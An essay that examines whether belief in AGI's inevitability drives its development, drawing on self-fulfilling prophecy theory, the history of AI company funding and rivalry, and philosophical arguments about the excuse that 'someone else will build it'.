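The sociologist Robert Merton named this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their savings, and others see the queue and join it out of fear. Within two days the bank fails, and anyone who believed the rumour can claim to have been right all along.

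Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. He gives the example of two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help cause the war. He contrasts this with astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet, which don't change its orbit.

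It is often hard to tell a self-fulfilling prophecy from a forecast that would have come true anyway. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. Suppose a teacher expects a student to do well, and the student does. The teacher's belief helped to produce the result if the student would have done badly under a teacher with low expectations. Otherwise, the teacher was just a good judge. Researchers have tested this by telling teachers that certain pupils, actually chosen at random, had unusual potential. Nobody can run the same experiment on AGI, because there is no comparable world where investors have never heard of it.

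Biggs adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy, the people involved must misunderstand what is happening. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so he calls it a convention. The founders of AI companies are harder to classify. They know that somebody has to build AGI, but many of them also say that others would build it without them. If that is wrong, they have mistaken an effect of their own belief for something that would happen anyway.

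### When two opposite beliefs are both correct

Suppose many funders will each invest in AGI only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of arriving by some date. Without their money the chance is 10%, and with it 80%. If they all believe the chance is 10%, they don't invest and it stays at 10%. If they all believe it is 80%, they invest and it becomes 80%. Either belief proves correct, so neither meets Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires a false belief. But both are what Biggs calls arbitrary, because a different belief would have created a different reality.

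Now suppose the chance of AGI without the funders' money is 75%. If they believed it was 10%, they would not invest, and their estimate would be far too low. If they believed it was 75%, they would invest and raise the chance to 80%. Only a belief of 80% would prove correct, and the money would make little difference to the chance.

| Chance without the money | Chance with the money | Beliefs that prove correct |
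|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% and 80% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% only |
| 10% | 30% | 10% only |

AGI is self-fulfilling to the extent that the money raises its chance of arriving, which it does by 70 percentage points in the top row and 5 in the middle one. The technology in the bottom row is too hard for the time. Optimists can fund it for a while, but they stop when they learn that the chance is only 30% even with their money.

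The example assumes many funders. A single funder that could pay for everything would see that the chance after investing was 80% and go ahead. A small funder can't change the odds alone, so it has to guess what the others will do.

The result also depends on the size of the payoff. The 50% threshold applies to a funder who would double its money if AGI arrived and lose everything if it didn't. If AGI would pay back ten times the investment, a 10% chance is enough to break even on average. Funders who put the chance at 10% would then invest too, and their pessimism would no longer prove correct. Promises of enormous rewards can therefore attract money from people who doubt AGI is coming.

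### How promises become deadlines

Sociologists have studied this process in other technologies. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, examine how a promise attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it easier to keep. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, stress that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when it needs funding but hasn't yet been shown to be useful.

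In *Promising technology* (1993), Van Lente argues that promises turn into requirements. Researchers say that a technology could do something valuable, funders and governments set targets based on that claim, and the researchers then have to meet them. One of his cases is the race for high-definition television. Japan developed a system, and European companies and governments started a rival one in 1986 to avoid falling behind. Both were largely analogue. Europe abandoned its system in 1993, and digital television later replaced Japan's. The belief that high-definition television was coming helped to produce it, but not in the form that Japan and Europe had spent so much on.

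Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that an industry came to use as a schedule. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, observed that the number of transistors that could economically fit on a chip had doubled in each of the previous four years. He projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, Moore said in 1975 that the industry had met his projection, and he lowered the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

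By then Moore was running Intel, which depended on other companies for its materials and manufacturing equipment. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Moore and his colleagues promoted it throughout the industry and helped set up national and international roadmaps. A firm that made chip-printing machines could then see what chipmakers would want several years later. If it was late, a rival would get the order. Each firm therefore had good reason to keep to the timetable as long as it expected the others to.

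MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* says Moore's law and the industry's pace had "seamlessly blended into one". But it calls the law an exception, because innovators are usually terrible at predicting their own progress. Mollick (2006) doubts even this case, finding that the law's actual performance doesn't justify the praise it receives. Moore halved the predicted rate after ten years, and a forecast that people revise to fit events will look more accurate than one they leave unchanged.

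Agreeing on a date doesn't solve the technical problems either. Intel planned to make chips with its 10-nanometre process by about 2016 but didn't produce them in volume until 2019.

On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes an older curve that predicted space travel. It predicted a satellite launch at about the time the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and a Moon landing decades earlier than the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke expected. Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or revealed a deeper trend. Soviet engineers were working in secret and had no reason to follow an American graph, which suggests that the trend was real. But nobody went back to the Moon for more than half a century after 1972 because governments had stopped paying for it, so even a trend that doesn't depend on a forecast can depend on funding.

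AGI has no industry-wide roadmap like the one for chips, and its definition is much vaguer than a transistor count. But individual companies set their own target dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which gives its staff a deadline and gives suppliers of chips and electricity a date they can plan around.

### Money

Belief in AGI probably mattered most before the companies had anything to sell. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference about superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, had helped start the conference. In February 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

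When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Anthropic made a more conventional pitch, predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, TechCrunch reported in April 2023. An investor who believes this has a reason to invest early, and the money helps create the predicted lead.

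The sums soon became much larger. Belsunces Gonçalves lists Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, a $40 billion funding round in April 2025 that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan that President Trump endorsed. OpenAI announced the 2025 round under the title "New funding to build towards AGI".

Not all of this money came from belief in AGI. Microsoft made its deal about two months after the release of ChatGPT, which had already attracted a huge number of users. Even investors who care only about AGI's potential rewards don't need to think it is likely. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly and being unprepared if superintelligence came early would be riskier.

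If every investor stopped believing in AGI, companies would still sell and improve coding assistants. That work would also bring AGI closer, so the belief probably makes less difference now than it did in 2015. But AI companies' current plans cost far more than their current sales can cover. Anthropic's commitments for chips and servers, for example, are many times its yearly revenue. Anyone who lends money for such plans has to expect very fast growth, even if they don't expect AGI.

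Rising share prices can also make investors' optimism look better founded than it is. Biggs describes investment bubbles as prophecies that fulfil themselves only for a time. Early investors earn high returns because later ones pay in, and those returns attract more people. In Boston after the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised investors a 50% return in 45 days from trading postal coupons. He never tried to trade them, and paid early investors with later investors' money. The comparison is limited because AI companies have real products and customers. But an investor who doubles their money on AI shares has mainly learned what other investors believe. If the products disappoint, the cycle will end and the investors' optimism will prove wrong.

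### How fear of rivals created more of them

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the next year Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI so that Google wouldn't build AI first. Emails from Musk's lawsuit show how fear of Google affected OpenAI's decisions. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman to offer researchers more money, because he thought DeepMind would otherwise beat OpenAI. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

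In September 2017 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever reminded Elon Musk that the company existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he had feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would create one. By December 2018 Musk had left the board, and he wrote that month that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year and had no chance of being relevant next to Google without a dramatic change. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a few months later, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019.

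Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded a rival, Anthropic. In later interviews, which provide most of the evidence about their motives, they have said that they had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and wanted to take safety more seriously. Musk had instead worried about who would own AGI. He founded xAI in 2023.

The new companies also made Google move faster, although people behind them had wanted to stop it from winning. Google had built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but had been slow to release it. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

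The emails are better evidence than essays because the people who wrote them weren't writing for the public, though lawyers and the companies chose which ones to release. They also show that fear of Google wasn't the only motive. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Biggs's test matters here because if the founders mainly wanted wealth or glory and used AGI's inevitability to justify themselves, persuading them that it wasn't inevitable would have changed little.

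Google might also have built large language models without these rivals, since its researchers had invented the transformer. By Clancy's estimates, someone else is likely to reach an important idea within twenty years, so the chain of foundings probably affected when today's systems arrived more than whether they would ever exist.

### Governments

Talk of a race can affect governments in the same way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, for instance by making it harder for countries to cooperate or discuss risks openly. An actual race can lead developers to neglect safety and can raise the risk of war. The winner, if there is one, may have too much power. The talk can also cause the race, because a government that hears it is behind will try to catch up.

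*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that the story of China's race to superintelligence comes mainly from people connected with the United States. If that is right, the situation is close to Merton's example of the two countries that expect war. American officials describe their limits on chip exports as defensive. China has responded by spending heavily on chips of its own, which Americans can then cite as proof that China is racing.

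But China had ambitions in AI before those limits. In 2017 it announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the main American chip controls date from October 2022. American talk can't have created China's wish to compete, which was already official policy, but it may have helped turn a contest over useful AI into one over superintelligence.

The atomic bomb shows that a government can act on such a fear even after it has turned out to be wrong. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the American project. By late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the Americans carried on, and the Soviet Union then had a real rival to match.

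### Public resignation

If voters think nobody can stop AGI, they have little reason to ask politicians to try, and politicians are less likely to pass restrictions that nobody demands. Most Americans don't seem to approve of the present course. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody ever should. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and people's answers about unfamiliar technology depend a lot on wording, so the exact figures are uncertain.

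People can want restraint on AI without expecting it. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that more than half of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and that more than half wanted more control. Pew asked about everyday AI rather than AGI, and its figures don't show whether people who feel powerless become less willing to support a law restricting AI.

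People seem to accept a restriction more readily when it is certain than when they might escape it, so calling something inevitable might reduce resistance to it. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told people that experts had found lower speed limits would make cities safer. Those who also read that the lower limits would definitely come into force liked the idea more than people who had read nothing about a law. Those who read that the law would probably come into force but had a small chance of failing liked it less.

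The same may be true of AGI. Telling people it is certain might make them accept it, while telling them it is very likely might provoke them to oppose it. But a speed limit is much easier to understand than AGI, and people who like an idea may not vote for it. Nor can anyone credibly guarantee AGI the way a government can announce a law as certain. Jedlička includes this kind of resistance, which psychologists call reactance, among the social processes that forecasts of AI's effects tend to leave out.

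### What the companies' essays can prove

Some critics look for the self-fulfilling process in what company leaders write. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". He finds four techniques in both:

- The author rejects the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan.
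- The author presents AGI as the next step in history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up years of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
- The author admits a risk but doesn't let it change the optimistic conclusion.
- The author makes his company seem necessary without mentioning its commercial interests.

Barkett concludes that such writing makes other futures hard to imagine. Two competitors with different attitudes to risk both write this way, so he thinks their position in the industry pushes them to do it.

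Barkett's reading of Altman is fair in places, but Altman also writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Altman argues that people must build much more infrastructure, which suggests he doesn't think the result is already settled. Barkett's evidence about Amodei is weaker still. The passage he quotes about where humanity was "already headed" concerns democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei calls this direction a tendency, if not inevitable.

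Two essays are also too few to show that leading an AI company explains the authors' style. Vernor Vinge called the singularity inevitable in 1983, when he had no AI company to promote. Separating the effect of leading a company from the effect of the belief would require comparing company leaders with enthusiasts who have no company. Barkett acknowledges that he examines only how the essays are written, not whether readers believe them.

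Belsunces Gonçalves examines statements by leading figures in AGI and sorts the uncertainties they leave open into nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. He argues that the leaders fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things that people take seriously because they appear to come from science. In his account, the fictions attract investment, the investment makes them look more credible, and private companies gain influence over decisions that ought to be democratic.

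Large investments followed large promises, but that alone doesn't show that the promises caused them. ChatGPT's success would have attracted money too. A better test would compare investors who heard the same sales figures but different claims about AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves also mistakenly places the open letter calling for a six-month pause after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, when the letter came out in March.

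He also holds that AGI isn't technically feasible. If he's right, belief in AGI can produce data centres, fortunes and political influence, but not AGI itself. The self-fulfilling prophecy would then be about the AI industry's importance, and AGI would belong in the bottom row of the funders' table.

### When belief fails or defeats itself

Japan's Fifth Generation project is a good precedent for that bottom row. The government launched it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. Americans and Europeans feared that they would fall behind. The American military started a programme that spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence over the following decade, and Britain started its own. Japan's project ended in 1992 without the intelligent computers it had promised, and funders in several countries lost interest in AI. The race had a feared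 rival, government money and confident experts, but the methods and computers of the time weren't good enough.

Today's methods work much better, so the comparison doesn't mean they will fail. It does show that the chance of AGI with full funding depends on the technology as well as on belief, so investors can't raise it to 80% just by agreeing that it is 80%.

A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" and mentions it only in a footnote. The warnings about mirror bacteria may be an example, since many biologists who might have made the bacteria turned against the idea because of them.

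Warnings about AI have had some effect of this kind. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Within two weeks, according to Fisher and Severini, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards global governance of AI, citing the warning as his reason. In 2026, when Amodei concluded that AI was speeding up dangerously, he called for a slower pace and delayed a model.

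But warnings that AGI is dangerous have also led people to build it. Yudkowsky's warnings helped inspire OpenAI, and Musk signed the letter asking for a pause the same month he registered xAI. Someone who hears that AGI is coming and dangerous can try to stop it or build it first, and the choice depends largely on whether they think it can be stopped. The claim that AGI is inevitable therefore encourages people to build it, apart from any effect of predicting that it is coming.

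Jedlička thinks the expectation of AGI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before AGI exists. For example, workers who expect to lose their jobs might organise against AI, and governments might change course in response. He criticises two scenarios in which AI gradually undermines society, because they include only feedback that makes the risks worse. He does not estimate how likely such an upheaval is, but public opposition could reduce the money and political support that AGI needs.

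Merton doubted that telling people the truth is enough to break a self-fulfilling prophecy. His main example was American trade unions that excluded Black workers as strikebreakers. Because the unions kept them out of so many jobs, some of these workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. Years of argument did little to change this, but strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. Companies and governments that build AGI because they expect others to are in a similar position. They would have a reason to change their minds if inspections showed that their rivals had stopped, but an essay arguing that AGI isn't inevitable gives them no such assurance.

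## Whether "someone else will build it" justifies building it

Many people at AI companies use their rivals' plans as a moral justification for building AGI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. AGI will be less dangerous if careful people build it.
3. We are more careful than the people who would build it without us.
4. Our taking part won't bring AGI sooner or make the race worse.

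They conclude that they should build it. This is a version of the replaceability argument, the claim that abstaining changes nothing because someone else would do the same thing. Their version goes a little further by implying that abstaining would make things worse.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, argues that the only good reason to try to build superintelligence at present is that someone else might build it. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He thinks superintelligence has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that its medical and economic benefits don't currently justify that risk. He adds that people can misuse the argument that someone else will build it, for instance by saying that others will build it anyway and they want to be part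 of the action. Elon Musk has said something similar about his own work on AI.

Almost any company can truthfully say that someone will build AGI without it, at least if governments don't intervene. It is harder for a company to show that it is unusually careful. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, but these companies can't all be the most careful.

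A careful company might also build AGI first without making anyone safer, because a careless rival could build its own six months later. Amodei's partial answer is that well-made AI systems would be among the best defences against badly made ones. But nobody knows whether the defenders would have the advantage.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's constitution relies on the first three premises when it says that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful developers should be at the frontier. Amodei's November 2026 essay describes a more ambitious founding idea, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He hoped Anthropic would make every company's models safer, including its own. It would publish safety methods that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract talented people its rivals also wanted to hire.

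When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this is mostly his recollection, though OpenAI did promise to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic made the same promise. Competition can also push companies to abandon such practices, and Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

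Amodei accepts that Anthropic may speed up the race. He says the leading company can do the most to raise other companies' standards, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The leader's rivals hurry to catch up, and some train their models on its models' answers. To justify Anthropic's part in the race, Amodei therefore has to claim that its influence on safety outweighs the harm from speed, and he thinks its record supports this.

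Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic is probably good for the world overall, but is less sure than he would like to be. He is wary of any argument for the company that relies on it doing good things even if they cripple its business.

### The world without the company

Suppose a company's founders want to know whether joining the race would make disaster more or less likely. The table gives illustrative figures for three possible worlds.

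| What happens | AGI arrives | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The company joins | Year 5 | 10% |
| It stays out, and its rivals go almost as fast | Year 5.5 | 12% |
| It stays out, and its rivals feel much less pressure to hurry | Year 7 | 8% |

If the rivals would go almost as fast, joining makes the world safer. If the company would be driving the race, joining makes it more dangerous. Let p be the chance that the rivals would go almost as fast. The risk of disaster without the company, in per cent, is then:

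12p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 4p

This is more than 10 only if p is above 50%, so on these figures the company should join only if it thinks its rivals would probably have gone almost as fast without it.

A short delay in AGI can matter much less than a small change in the risk of disaster. If AGI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, waiting two more years for it would mean about 12 million deaths that it could have prevented. If a disaster would kill everyone, cutting its probability from 10% to 8% would save about 160 million lives on average.

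The company is badly placed to estimate p impartially, because its founders stand to get rich if they settle on a high estimate. Outsiders would find p just as hard to estimate, but they don't have that incentive. Suppose an honest estimate is 40%. The risk without the company is then 9.6%, and it should stay out. If its founders persuade themselves that p is 60%, the risk without them seems to be 10.4%, and they will think they have a duty to join. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed out, so they won't find out that their estimate was too high.

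A company can also be right to stay in a race that it was wrong to join. Carlsmith imagines today's AI industry with and without Anthropic and prefers it with Anthropic. This may be a good reason not to close the company now, but it doesn't show that its founders were right to start it. If Anthropic has already made its rivals hurry, closing it won't make them slow down again, so it may no longer be possible for AGI to arrive as late as year 7.

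Carlsmith notes that the comparison is also difficult because it requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Many of them might be working on safety at other companies, in government or at nonprofits.

### The chemist and the weapons job

Philosophers discussed this kind of argument long before AI companies used it. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and could get a job developing chemical weapons, which he morally opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with much more zeal.

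George's case for taking the job is better in one respect than the case for starting an AI company. He would fill an existing vacancy, so the number of weapons researchers would stay the same, whereas the founders of a new AI company add a competitor.

Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse the job, even if refusing would lead to more weapons. He argued that people are especially responsible for what they do themselves, and that taking the job would go against George's deepest commitments. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), MacAskill accepts this about George but denies that working for a harmful organisation is always wrong. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than his replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

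Schindler's example suits MacAskill's purpose but fits AI companies poorly. His factories did less harm because they were bad at making munitions, whereas Anthropic's influence over its rivals depends partly on its models being among the best.

People who judge an act only by its consequences can't appeal to George's integrity as Williams does. They condemn an act if its results are bad overall (Kagan 2011), so it seems that George should take the job. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, accepts this way of judging acts but shows that "someone else will do it" is often a poor excuse. He observes that it could also excuse a hired killer or a torturer, since there is always someone else to do such work.

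The obvious reply is to ask what would happen if everyone acted that way, but Glover rejects it. If we describe the act fully, everyone who copied the chemist would be taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. Their all doing so would change nothing. He looks instead for effects that the excuse leaves out:

- The chemist could do useful research somewhere else, which his replacement might not.
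- His refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues.
- He could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he took the job intending to work slowly, he would have to deceive people constantly, and might become dishonest in the rest of his life.

Glover also describes "spirals", in which each person's act makes others more likely to do the same. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. New AI companies seem to have had this effect on Google and on one another. But Glover admits that side effects don't always favour refusal. An unknown chemist with a large family and no other offers might do no overall harm by taking the job.

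Glover's best-known example concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Each says he has harmed nobody, because no villager would miss a single bean, but together they have taken everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

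One company's work probably makes no difference to whether AGI ever exists, just as one extra vote usually makes no difference to who wins an election. But each company can change when AGI arrives, and these changes add up. If twenty companies each bring AGI one month closer, people have twenty fewer months to prepare, so no company can excuse itself by saying that its own month was too short to matter.

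Derek Parfit extended this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit holds that both acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

Another of his cases is more favourable to Anthropic. A man has been poisoned and will soon die in pain. A second person can save a third only by an act that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person acts rightly and that only the poisoner harms the man, because the second person wouldn't have acted this way if there had been no poison.

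An AI company could use the same defence if it would not be building AGI unless others were. Carlsmith's reasoning meets that condition, but Amodei's doesn't quite, because he calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He says he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up the search for treatments for disease, which is a reason to build it even if nobody else would. To the extent that he relies on such benefits, he has to show that they justify the risk, whatever his rivals plan to do.

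### Predicting and deciding

Someone building AGI who says "AGI is coming anyway" is talking about their own plans as well as making a forecast. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished predictions, which speakers support with evidence, from expressions of intention, which they support by explaining why the action would be a good idea. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" is usually an expression of intention.

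Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that people normally come to know what they will do by deciding, without studying evidence about themselves. Someone who claims to know from past behaviour alone exactly what they will do is treating the act as outside their control. The philosopher Isaac Levi later argued that people who are still deliberating shouldn't assign probabilities to their own options, because they can't treat an option as open while forecasting whether they will choose it.

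Levi's view is probably too strict. Alan Hájek replied in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016) that people can have reasonable probabilities for their own choices. A smoker who is deciding whether to quit may know that most of her earlier attempts failed, and she would be foolish to ignore that when making plans. But the fact that she will probably smoke tomorrow doesn't give her a reason to do so.

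In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave an example of when a prediction about your own behaviour should affect your decision. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts he will never write the review, so they conclude that he should decline. Likewise, a company that plans to reach the frontier and stop if AI becomes too dangerous should ask whether it would really stop. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. That doubt counts against joining the race, but a prediction that the company will keep building does not justify its doing so.

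Suppose a company's analysts give a 90% chance that someone will build AGI by 2032. Part of that 90% comes from the company's own plans, so its board can't use the figure to justify those plans. The board needs to know what the chance would be if the company stopped. A drop to 85% would mean the company makes little difference to whether AGI arrives by then, while a drop to 50% would mean it makes a large one.

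### When every company reasons this way

Suppose there are five leading companies, and the chance that AGI arrives is 85% if only one of them stops but 20% if they all do. Each company can correctly say that AGI will probably arrive without it. But if the five chief executives told one another that AGI was coming anyway, they would mostly be describing their own companies' plans, which they could decide together to change.

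This doesn't show that any one of them should stop alone. Some decision theorists think a person should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons in a similar way, which might mean each company should drop out. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will keep going whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice is not linked to theirs in the way this argument requires.

His reply is good, but it depends on which competitors are like that. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has said he would probably support a pause that everyone joined, so at least one major rival may not be. The reply also doesn't excuse a company for failing to seek an agreement. Carlsmith supports enforced limits on superintelligence and thinks that a wiser, better coordinated world would not yet let any company build it, including Anthropic.

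Belief in inevitability can also make people feel less responsible than they are. Drago coined the word "technocalvinism" for the view that technology's course is fixed and nobody is to blame for speeding it up. He named it after John Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save and whom to damn. Even if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, a company that brings it forward by two years is still responsible for its early arrival.

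### An employee who left

Jacob Coxon rejected the argument by quitting. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, which makes models more capable. According to his account, quoted by NDTV, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not start inside a private company.

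*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. His question implies that at least the people whose work the companies need still have a choice about what happens.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. But he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners in future. He also said that people sometimes seemed too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear could help them justify pushing ahead. If he is right, they are probably overestimating how fast their rivals would go without them, which makes joining a race look safer than it is.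 He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his impression is limited evidence about the company.

Two colleagues who agreed with much of what he wrote have stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who does safety research there, wrote that developers keep building AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible competitors would misuse it or build it less safely. He stays because he hopes his work will make extinction less likely.

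Being replaceable reduces the difference an employee makes, whether they leave or stay. MacAskill gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would save nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. Coxon's leaving hardly slows AI down if someone else can do his old job almost as well, and Marks's staying hardly makes AI safer if the same is true of his job. Employees who use replaceability to excuse the harm in their work can't then ignore it when they count the good.

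The most sought-after researchers are also less replaceable than the argument assumes. Drago says Meta offered one of them $1 billion and reportedly had to add another $500 million before he accepted. A company wouldn't pay that much if the next candidate were nearly as good.

Glover thought that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a huge effect on others, while most people's would attract little notice. Coxon was not famous, but his post had over 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million (Fortune, 2026). Public attention doesn't necessarily slow AI development. Amodei called for a slower pace the same month, but he gave other reasons.

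Money makes both decisions harder to judge. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes it more believable that he was sincere, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares if he stayed long enough to receive them. He acknowledges that choosing safety over profit could then cost him a lot of money, but he wants money to donate, support his family and fund his own projects. He has said he will keep reconsidering.

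MacAskill warns that people who take a lucrative job for good reasons may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests they declare their intentions publicly, or even bind themselves legally, to make it harder to change course. Safety researchers could similarly state in advance what would make them resign.

That is hard to do precisely. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view in an interview that a reader quotes in the comments on Carlsmith's post. He said that as head of an AI company, he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would first ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on.
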